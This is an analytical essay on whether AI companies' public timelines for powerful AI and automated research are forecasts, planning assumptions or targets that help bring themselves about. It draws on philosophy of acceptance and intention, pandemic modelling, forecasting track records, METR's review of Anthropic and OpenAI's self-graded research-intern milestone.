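Some widely trusted forecasters also influence what they forecast. Central banks publish inflation forecasts, and businesses that expect 2 percent inflation tend to set prices and wages accordingly, which helps to produce it. The banks count on this effect. People accept it partly because the law usually sets a central bank's goal and its staff do not profit when inflation reaches the target.

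Epidemic modellers influenced the course of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published a study known as Report 9. White recounts in *How models change the world* that the team predicted Britain's health service would be overwhelmed within weeks without drastic action, and that the government changed its policy within days.

*Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) traces the influence of the Imperial projections on scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. Early in March, the government's scientific advisers were still offering it a choice of measures. On 16 March they discussed the Imperial paper, including a graph that showed how far demand for intensive care would exceed the number of beds. Two days later they specifically recommended closing schools. The government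 adopted almost all of the measures the Imperial team had proposed. The projections may also have led individuals to see fewer people. This is harder to show, but people in many places did reduce their contacts before any rules required it.

Because these measures steered the epidemic away from the worst scenario, some critics later called the model too pessimistic. Van Basshuysen and his co-authors reply that a prediction describes what will happen, while a projection describes what would happen under stated assumptions. The worst scenario assumed no further measures, so avoiding it by taking such measures did not show that the projection was wrong. They suggest that the misunderstanding may still have done harm, because doubts about the Imperial projections contributed to the government's reluctance to impose a short lockdown that autumn, when its advisers were calling for one.

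They argue that people should judge such models by their influence as well as their accuracy. They compare the modellers to a doctor who warns a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking, drinking and avoiding exercise. If the patient changes his habits and lives, nobody thinks less of the doctor. But they also say "there should be no wishful modelling." People may judge a model's influence afterwards, but modellers should not build or choose a model for the influence it will have.

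*Performative paternalism* (2025), a reply to their paper, interprets them as accepting that influence can be a purpose of modelling in its own right, which seems to go further than their safeguard allows. It also points out that, on their account, the Covid models' influence was desirable because it matched the public's wish to keep the pandemic in check. A developer whose announcement speeds up AI can't assume that the public shares its goal.

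The pandemic case shows that a forecaster can be trusted even when the forecast foreseeably influences the outcome, but it is weaker support for trusting AI developers. The Imperial team published projections for several policies, whereas Anthropic gave one window, "late 2026 or early 2027", without saying how it would change if governments or investors behaved differently. Other researchers could test how sensitive the Imperial model was to its assumptions, but much of the evidence behind a developer's date stays inside the company. Developers also have a financial interest in what they predict, unlike a doctor who predicts a heart attack. They are more like a surgeon who recommends an operation at a clinic he owns. Their forecasts, like his recommendation, may well be right, but should be checked by someone independent.

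### How accurate company leaders have been

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by company leaders, AI researchers, the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events). He also scored his own forecasts, some from a March 2025 article arguing that AGI might well arrive by 2030 and others from a forecasting panel he joined that August.

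| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
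| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had expected more progress than most, but he still underestimated it on the two tests. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. For the most part, company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, and "only a little". Todd found that someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

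*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a stricter assessment by AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent forecasts by August 2026 and counted only one as correct, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code.

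These verdicts are compatible. In March 2025, Amodei gave his forecast about code "3 to 6 months" (quoted in jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*). Under Todd's rule, it could come true as late as September 2026 and still count as slightly optimistic, while under the Ledger's it is wrong once the deadline passes. Five forecasts are also a very small sample, and the Ledger focuses on the "loudest" ones, which are probably bolder than what company leaders usually say.

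As of early December 2026, Anthropic's predicted date for powerful AI has not yet arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called Anthropic the only AI company known to have an official AGI timeline, proposed ways to test the prediction and gave reasons for doubting it. AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October, so Anthropic's description of powerful AI no longer looks far-fetched in that field. But the definition covers most disciplines and includes working alone for weeks and operating laboratory equipment.

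Todd's rule is not much help with a forecast this long. Anthropic published its forecast about two years before the end of the window it predicted. If the rule means adding up to a year, the forecast would still look good with powerful AI arriving as late as early 2028, or early 2031 if the rule means tripling the wait.

### What a good record shows

The record counts against the charge that announcements are empty marketing. Progress has arrived within months of the dates company leaders gave, while nearly everyone with less to gain predicted it too late. There would be no particular reason for either if the leaders had picked dates only to impress investors. One commenter on *AGI Hype* reasonably wrote that even if dishonest people had an incentive to predict AGI, this would not change the commenter's own view that it was imminent. The essay's author replied, also reasonably, that nobody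 should believe AGI is imminent solely because the industry says so.

But influence could also make a developer look like the better forecaster. Suppose a developer announces that a system will arrive in 12 months, outsiders expect it in 36, and it arrives in 18. If everyone believed the announcement, it moved the expected arrival 24 months earlier. With a feedback strength of 0.1, each month of that shift shortened development by 0.1 months, for a total of 2.4. The system would have taken 20.4 months without the announcement, which is still closer to the developer's forecast than to the outsiders'. With a feedback strength of 0.6, the shift shortened development by 14.4 months. The system would then have taken 32.4 months without the announcement, close to the outsiders' forecast of 36.

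The lower strength better fits the evidence on investment. Most of the changes that Todd measured also happened within 18 months, which is too soon for new money to have paid for many new data centres. So foresight probably explains most of the company leaders' recent record. But earlier promises of AGI helped fund the compute that developers used in 2025 and 2026, and the influence of those promises is much harder to rule out.

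Company leaders can also forecast well because they know their own plans. An executive who has seen next year's training budget has an advantage over a superforecaster who has not, even if both understand the technology equally well. Sometimes the advantage is larger, because a developer that can prepare for a test is in a good position to predict its score. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and that the mathematicians who contributed to it did not know this at the time. Such access can't explain how AI has since solved open problems, because nobody had the solutions.

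### The updates of November 2026

Outside forecasters moved their dates forward in November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

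METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

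*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. The term roughly means an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given such an AI a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group called METR's assessment the "single biggest source" of the change.

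Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also moved strongly towards shorter timelines, provided "we take the METR report at face value." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He wondered why anyone had needed to hear from METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their pace.

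METR's judgement seems independent. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it used free access to the company's models, and it has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey in one of the company's risk reports gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging such things. In its November review, it also disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold.

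The evidence is less independent than the judgement based on it. Anthropic supplied the internal data, and outsiders cannot check the parts it redacted. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also depend heavily on companies' data, as the table shows.

| Method | Main source of data | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| The group's full model, fitted to METR's estimate | METR's assessment of Anthropic | February 2027 |
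| Continuing the recent pace of progress | METR's assessment of Anthropic | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the automation of research tasks | A graph from Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Continuing the growth in how much AI speeds up work | Self-reports | Mid-2028 |

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may be too optimistic. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which experienced programmers using the AI tools of early 2025 took 19 percent longer but believed they had been 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

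Anthropic's statements, METR's assessment and the AI Futures Project's new dates rest on much of the same evidence, so treating them as three separate sources counts that evidence three times. Tests of publicly available models provide better corroboration. In April, the AI Futures Project had already shortened its timelines, mainly because of METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported further METR tests of public models, which also found rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research. It added that these abilities were getting harder to measure. The public evidence therefore supports the direction of the November updates, but the claim that AI research at Anthropic had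 doubled its pace still depends mostly on what Anthropic let METR see.

METR's assessment is also relevant to how much announcements influence progress. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. If AI systems are doing most of the extra work, investors' reactions to an announced date contributed little to the recent speed-up. But investors still had to pay for compute to keep growing at its earlier rate, and other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

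### *AI 2027* and forecasters with less at stake

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described how automated AI research might lead to superintelligence within a few years. According to Todd, events have since moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he considered. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

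The scenario's accuracy helps the developers' defence. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote it, sell no AI models and want development to slow down, yet their dates were as early as the companies', so it was possible to reach such dates without a developer's financial interests. They gain attention from an alarming forecast, but they have been willing to make theirs less alarming. In late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, before he and his colleagues began moving their dates earlier again in 2026. In August, before METR's assessment, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had barely changed.

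*AI 2027*'s authors do not appear to have said whether they think it could fulfil itself. Their recent forecasts suggest they would like it to be self-defeating. In November they wrote that if a superhuman AI researcher was coming in 2027, it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the most advanced development. They also made the forecast conditional on nobody doing so, which makes it a projection in van Basshuysen's sense, so a pause would not show that they had been wrong.

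A forecast can influence events even if its authors hope it proves wrong. A detailed account of automated research arriving in 2027 could also give investors and rival companies a target. Nobody has shown that *AI 2027* had this effect, and its authors would presumably regret it if it did. Their good intentions are evidence that the forecast was disinterested, but not that it had no influence.

### Telling foresight from influence

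Sealed forecasts would help show whether developers are predicting progress or causing it. A developer could give an auditor its dates for a set of milestones, and the auditor could publish some at random and keep the rest secret until the dates had passed. If the secret forecasts were as accurate as the published ones, outsiders' reactions could not explain the accuracy. The developer would still know its dates and work towards them, so the test would not distinguish accurate prediction from the effects of internal targets.

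Comparing announcements with sealed forecasts would also test whether the announcements are disinterested. If a company's public dates were regularly earlier than its sealed ones, it would be adjusting them for its audience. METR could make a similar comparison because it had access to Anthropic's private risk report, and there the public version made progress sound slower.

Researchers could also compare developers' forecasts of capabilities that depend heavily on money with their forecasts of capabilities that depend on it little. If developers forecast well mainly because their announcements bring in compute, they should do best on systems that need huge new data centres and worse on advances that a small team can make cheaply. Forecasts a few months ahead are also useful, because money raised by an announcement in March cannot produce a working data centre by June. Accuracy over such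 a short period would probably reflect foresight, or at least the developer's knowledge of its own unreleased models.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. If independent forecasters agreed with a developer, that would be good evidence that the developer's date was reasonable, provided they had not taken it from the developer. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes.

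Even an accurate forecast from someone with no stake in the companies and no contact with them could not rule out that announcements affect timelines. If OpenAI's announced date speeds up its suppliers and rivals, an outsider who privately wrote down the same date would be just as accurate as OpenAI. Only a comparison between announced and unannounced dates would reveal the effect, and developers that are raising money have little reason to withhold a randomly chosen half of their dates.

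## Whether the announcements can be mere planning assumptions

A developer can avoid defending its announced date as a forecast by saying that it is only planning around the date, which doesn't require believing it. The European Commission answered its critics similarly, saying it was preparing for different scenarios.

### Acceptance without belief

Suppose a garage tells a driver that repairing her car will probably cost £300 but might cost £900. She sets aside £900 and postpones a holiday. If a friend offered her a bet on the final bill, she would guess £300. These figures are consistent because budgeting too little may leave her without a car, whereas a wrong guess only loses her the bet.

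Philosophers would say that the driver accepts the £900 bill without believing in it. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to take a proposition for granted in one context but not in another. This kind of acceptance is more than supposition or pretence, since the driver gives up her holiday. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, quotes one of Bratman's examples, in which a soldier writes in a letter that he doubts he will live through the day, then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will, because he could not plan the day otherwise.

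Cohen (1992), in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, drew a similar distinction. He defined accepting a proposition as having "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it (quoted in Frankish 2004, *The premising machine*). Someone who accepts a proposition uses it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. Cohen held that acceptance, unlike belief, can be chosen at will and doesn't come in degrees. The driver may think there is a 20 percent chance of a £900 bill, but she either budgets for it or doesn't.

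By this standard, a developer can sensibly plan for an automated researcher by March 2028 even if it thinks that date is unlikely. Preparing safeguards too early means spending some money sooner than necessary, whereas a developer that prepares them too late may have to choose between delaying the system and running it unsafely.

A developer may sensibly assume a later date when it orders chips than when it plans for safety, because the cautious assumption is a late date for spending and an early one for safety. A company that says it is "planning for 2028" therefore tells people little unless it also says what it is planning.

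People can also believe something without accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Bratman's example of someone who believes a ladder is stable but checks it before climbing, because so much depends on it. OpenAI took this attitude to its own safety research in September 2026, when it wrote that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" with capabilities. It could have thought such progress likely and still refused to rely on it.

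Paglieri argues that beliefs and goals can explain Bratman's examples without a separate attitude of acceptance. On his view, the driver believes that a £900 bill is possible and badly wants to be able to pay it. If he is right, every planning assumption reveals something about the planner's beliefs. A developer that prepares for March 2028 must at least think that date possible and think that being unprepared would have serious consequences. Bratman could probably agree, since his planners have reasons for what they accept. A developer can therefore deny that its planning date is its best estimate, but it can't say that the date is unrelated to its expectations.

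### What publication changes

The driver's plan works well as long as the mechanic doesn't know about it. If she tells him that she has set aside £900, he may find £900 worth of faults. Telling him would then have helped make her assumption true, although she never believed it. Explaining that £900 was not a forecast would not help, because he was interested only in what she was prepared to pay.

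An AI developer's suppliers and rivals are in much the same position as the mechanic. A chip maker that hears of OpenAI's plan for March 2028 learns roughly when OpenAI will want more chips, whether or not the plan succeeds. A rival learns that OpenAI will spend the next two years trying to automate research. The Information reported in 2026 that many researchers think the first company that achieves recursive self-improvement will pull so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. A rival that shares this view has a reason to hurry even if it thinks OpenAI has only a small chance of meeting its date.

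A published planning date also doesn't show how confident the developer is. A developer that is 90 percent sure of March 2028 and one that is 15 percent sure can both truthfully say they are planning for it. An investor might want to finance the first and avoid the second, but hears the same date from both. Cohen's book discusses whether listeners should presume that a statement expresses what its author believes. Several journalists made this presumption when they reported OpenAI's dates as predictions.

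People who hear a planning date may not share the planner's reasons for choosing it. A student in 2025 might be deciding whether to start a five-year doctorate in machine learning. A 15 percent chance of an automated researcher by March 2028 would be a good reason for OpenAI to prepare its safeguards, but not for her to give up a career. She may still give it up if she mistakes the planning date for a forecast.

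Investors who make the same mistake could cause the system to arrive sooner. Suppose a developer thinks 2031 is the most likely date and 2028 is unlikely, but announces that it is planning for 2028. Investors who had also expected 2031 now expect the system three years earlier. With a feedback strength of 0.1, that shift would bring the arrival forward by between three and four months.

A company can drop a planning assumption quickly, but the effects of having published it may last for years. If investors funded data centres because of an announced date, the data centres would presumably be put to other uses if the developer withdrew the date. OpenAI reallocated its own computing power in a similar way in August 2026, when it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the next week, the computing power it gave to those models fell by 59 percent, and other models took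 up about 85 percent of what this freed.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's goal of automating AI research is the best case for testing this defence, because the deadline for its AI research intern has passed. Altman warned that OpenAI might miss the goal when he announced it in October 2025, and he said the company aimed to run these systems on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

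Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that Altman also called the goals the "core thrust of our research program." Unlike the driver, who budgets £900 for a large bill but does nothing to run one up, OpenAI was working hard to make its assumption true. March 2028 was therefore a target as well as a planning assumption, even before anyone outside the company had heard of it. Anthropic's date was closer to a pure planning assumption when Anthropic used it to advise the government on how much electricity to provide, though Anthropic was also trying to build what it told others to prepare for.

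By March 2026 OpenAI was reorganising its research around the goal. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Heaven (2026) reported for MIT Technology Review that the company now called this goal a "North Star" for the next few years. It would combine work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Pachocki told Heaven that people would be able to delegate to the intern tasks "that would take a person a few days." He considered Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a very early version of the full researcher.

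Bratman offers a reason why a goal would have this effect. Plans usually start incomplete, and people have to fill in the details so that the parts fit together. A plan also rules out options that conflict with it. Once OpenAI had settled on March 2028, its managers had to decide which teams would do what by when, and they had a reason to turn down projects that did not help. But a private goal would have had the same effects, so the reorganisation is weak evidence that the announcement mattered. Publicity may have made the goal harder to abandon, since OpenAI would have had to explain the change.

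On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, "according to our measurements." Its definition of that goal covered well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported "strong progress" towards the automated researcher.

The figure that attracted most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI had compared the total time that agents ran in its research organisation in mid-August with the time that people worked, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the 3.1 days as "research output," but they measure running time. A researcher who leaves four agents running for a little over six hours uses 3.1 agent-workdays, even if all four fail. Jungco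 (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautioned that readers may take the number to mean extra researchers.

OpenAI was fairly careful in interpreting its measurements, calling them preliminary and expecting research as a whole to speed up less than they suggested. Its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had far more compute than in 2025. Agents still did very little high-level planning, and people set the priorities and judged the results. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

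OpenAI published further results in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Tasks of a few hours are much shorter than the "few days" in OpenAI's definition. This does not show that OpenAI was wrong to declare success, because its definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate. But the definition is so loose that it is hard to say what result would have counted as a failure.

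Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, which did the work, had also set and defined the goal, taken the measurements and announced the result. The same may happen in 2028, since Altman said at the outset that OpenAI wanted to build an automated researcher "and define what that means" (quoted in TechRadar).

The evidence on whether OpenAI made the goal easier along the way is mixed. In March, six months before the company declared success, Pachocki had already mentioned tasks that take a few days, so OpenAI probably did not shorten them to fit the outcome. But Heaven wrote that the intern would take on a small number of specific research problems "by itself", and in September it was working under human direction. Heaven may have overstated the plan, or OpenAI may have lowered its ambitions. If an outside examiner had fixed a test in October 2025, it would have settled the question.

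### Why hitting a target differs from forecasting well

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, asked what separates a prediction from an expression of intention. The same sentence can be either. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* gives the example "I am going to fail this exam." A student who has not revised might say it as a prediction, based on how little she knows. A student who wants to get out of medical school might say it as an intention, and would explain it with her reasons for wanting to fail. "We will have a research intern by September" can also be either. It needs evidence that the intern will exist if it is a prediction, and a reason for building one if it is an intention.

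In *Intention*, Anscombe illustrated the difference with an example that Thompson (1998) retells. A shopper has a list of things to buy, and a detective follows him and lists what the shopper puts in his basket. If either list does not match the basket, the shopper changes what is in the basket, while the detective corrects his list.

Like a shopper with a list, OpenAI could act to make the result match its plan. If its AI research intern had fallen behind schedule in the spring of 2026, OpenAI could have put more people and compute on the project, while an outside forecaster could only have changed its predicted date. Loosening the definition of an intern instead would have been like changing the shopping list to match what was already in the basket.

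OpenAI's success in September is therefore mainly evidence that it can meet its own goals. This makes the March 2028 goal somewhat more believable, because a company that has met one goal is more likely to meet the next. The success is weaker evidence that OpenAI can predict things it does not control, such as when its rivals will automate their research or how governments will respond.

A target may still commit a developer to a forecast. Many philosophers think that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. David Velleman goes further and describes an intention as a belief that fulfils itself, because the person who holds it wants it to come true and acts accordingly. If either view is right, a developer that sincerely announces a target has also made a forecast, and can't avoid criticism of it by calling it a plan.

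But people also aim at things they don't expect to achieve. A basketball player with a second left may shoot from the halfway line without predicting that the ball will go in. Altman's warning that OpenAI might "totally fail" suggests that he was using "goal" this way. Such a goal implies that success is possible and worth attempting, but the developer has to say separately how likely it is.

### The argument against "mere"

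A critic can object to the word "mere" without accusing the developer of secretly believing its date:

1. A developer can plan around a date without publishing it.
2. Publishing the date has effects that private planning would not have.
3. The developer can foresee these effects.
4. The need to plan is therefore not enough to justify publishing the date, and the developer must have some other reason.

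The first premise is mostly true. A developer has to tell suppliers and new staff something about its schedule, but it can do so in confidence. With thousands of people involved, the date might well leak. A leak would have some of the same effects as an announcement, though investors and officials would probably give a leaked date less weight than one announced by the chief executive.

A developer can answer the second premise by pointing out that silence has effects too. If OpenAI had said nothing in October 2025, people would still have seen its enormous orders for compute and guessed at the reason. Some might have guessed an even earlier date. Others would have kept assuming that automated research was decades away and made no preparations. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a developer could avoid influencing events by keeping quiet, but it does not show that an announcement and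 silence have the same effects. The developer still has to compare them.

The usual reply to the third premise is that foreseeing an effect is different from intending it. Someone who takes a pill for hay fever may know that it will make her drowsy without taking it for that reason. A developer might similarly foresee that its date will hurry its rivals and regret this. The distinction matters if the charge is manipulation, but it does not change the feedback, which depends on how people react, whatever the developer intended. Someone who knows that a pill will make her drowsy should avoid driving, and a developer that knows its announcement will hurry others similarly has a reason to limit the effect if it can do so easily.

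OpenAI has another reason for publishing, which is that the public has a claim to know. It wrote in September that people need to understand where AI is heading to have "a meaningful voice in how it develops." It also wants the law to require companies, itself included, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. This is a strong reason, because if a company was reorganising itself to automate research within two and a half years, it would be worse for everyone else to find out only when it succeeded.

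However, the public's claim to know justifies publishing more than a date. People who want to prepare need to know how likely the date is and what could change it, and a planning assumption includes neither. A developer that appeals to the public interest should therefore also publish its forecast.

### Other ways to announce a plan

A developer can plan around a date and still announce it in a way that weakens its self-fulfilling effect. The table shows how OpenAI might have worded its goal in October 2025. The probabilities and alternative dates are invented.

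| Method | Possible announcement |
|---|---|
| Separate the target from the forecast | "We are aiming for March 2028, and we think we have a 30 percent chance of making it." |
| Give a range | "We are 80 percent sure that it will take between two and ten years." |
| State what the date depends on | "We expect it in 2028 if investors fund all the compute we have planned, and in 2030 if they fund half. A new law on training could delay it further." |
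| Leave forecasts to outsiders | "We are working on it. Independent forecasters can judge when we are likely to succeed." |

Separating the target from the forecast is probably the easiest change. Staff could still organise their work around March 2028, while investors would know that the company expected to miss it. The drawback for the developer is that a 30 percent chance is less inspiring than a date, to both staff and funders. Listeners may also drop the probability when they repeat the announcement. Despite Altman's warnings, Bellan's headline still said that OpenAI "will have" its researcher by 2028, though people might be more likely to repeat a number than a general warning. Separating the two does little to calm a race, because rivals still learn what the developer is trying to build.

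A range should make investors rely less on the announcement. In the earlier example from Morris and Shin's model, an investor with a motive to coordinate heard "3 years" from the developer, estimated 9 from her own research and planned for 5. If the developer instead gave a range that made its announcement half as precise as her research, she would plan for 6.

But an honest range may be too wide to be useful. A government that hears "two to ten years" can't tell whether to act in this budget or the next. People also tend to repeat the early end of a range, as they did with Amodei's "as early as 2026". And a company that fears underbuilding much more than overbuilding may order its data centres based on the early end alone.

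If a date depends on something that listeners would not expect, leaving out the condition can mislead them. *A Conditional Intent to Perform*, an article on the law of promises, discusses an Alabama case in which a woman said she intended to buy a property but didn't mention that this depended on her finding a tenant. The article explains that her statement was false because the other side had no reason to assume such a condition. Most people understand that a war could delay OpenAI's plans, but fewer would guess how much its March 2028 date depends on continued funding from investors.

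In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that whether to proceed with recursive self-improvement must depend on keeping humans in control and on democratic choices. Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Pachocki published an essay the same day in which he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Pachocki thought that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer." OpenAI nevertheless repeated its target of March 2028 without connecting it to the conditions it had described, and gave no later date in case it slows down.

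Stating the conditions can strengthen the feedback. Investors who read "2028 if investors fund all of it, 2030 if they fund half" learn exactly what their money would buy, and the sentence could come from a sales pitch. Rivals also learn how much the developer plans to spend. Stating the conditions would still be more useful to the public than giving only a date, because a legislator could also see what would slow the work down.

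Leaving forecasts to outsiders would avoid the developer's conflict of interest, but the forecasts might be worse. Company leaders have recently predicted progress better than most people, partly because they know their own plans and unreleased models. A developer could share this information with an evaluator in confidence, as Anthropic did with METR. The evaluator would then depend on the company's data, and the evaluator's forecast might influence people more than the developer's would, because they would trust it more. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic, other forecasters moved their dates within weeks.

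For its remaining goal, OpenAI's most practical choice is probably to state a target, a probability and the main conditions together, which would take only a few sentences. An outside examiner could also set the test for an automated researcher before March 2028. OpenAI would then no longer be the only judge of its own success, although the test might look outdated by that date or be one that OpenAI could train its models to pass.
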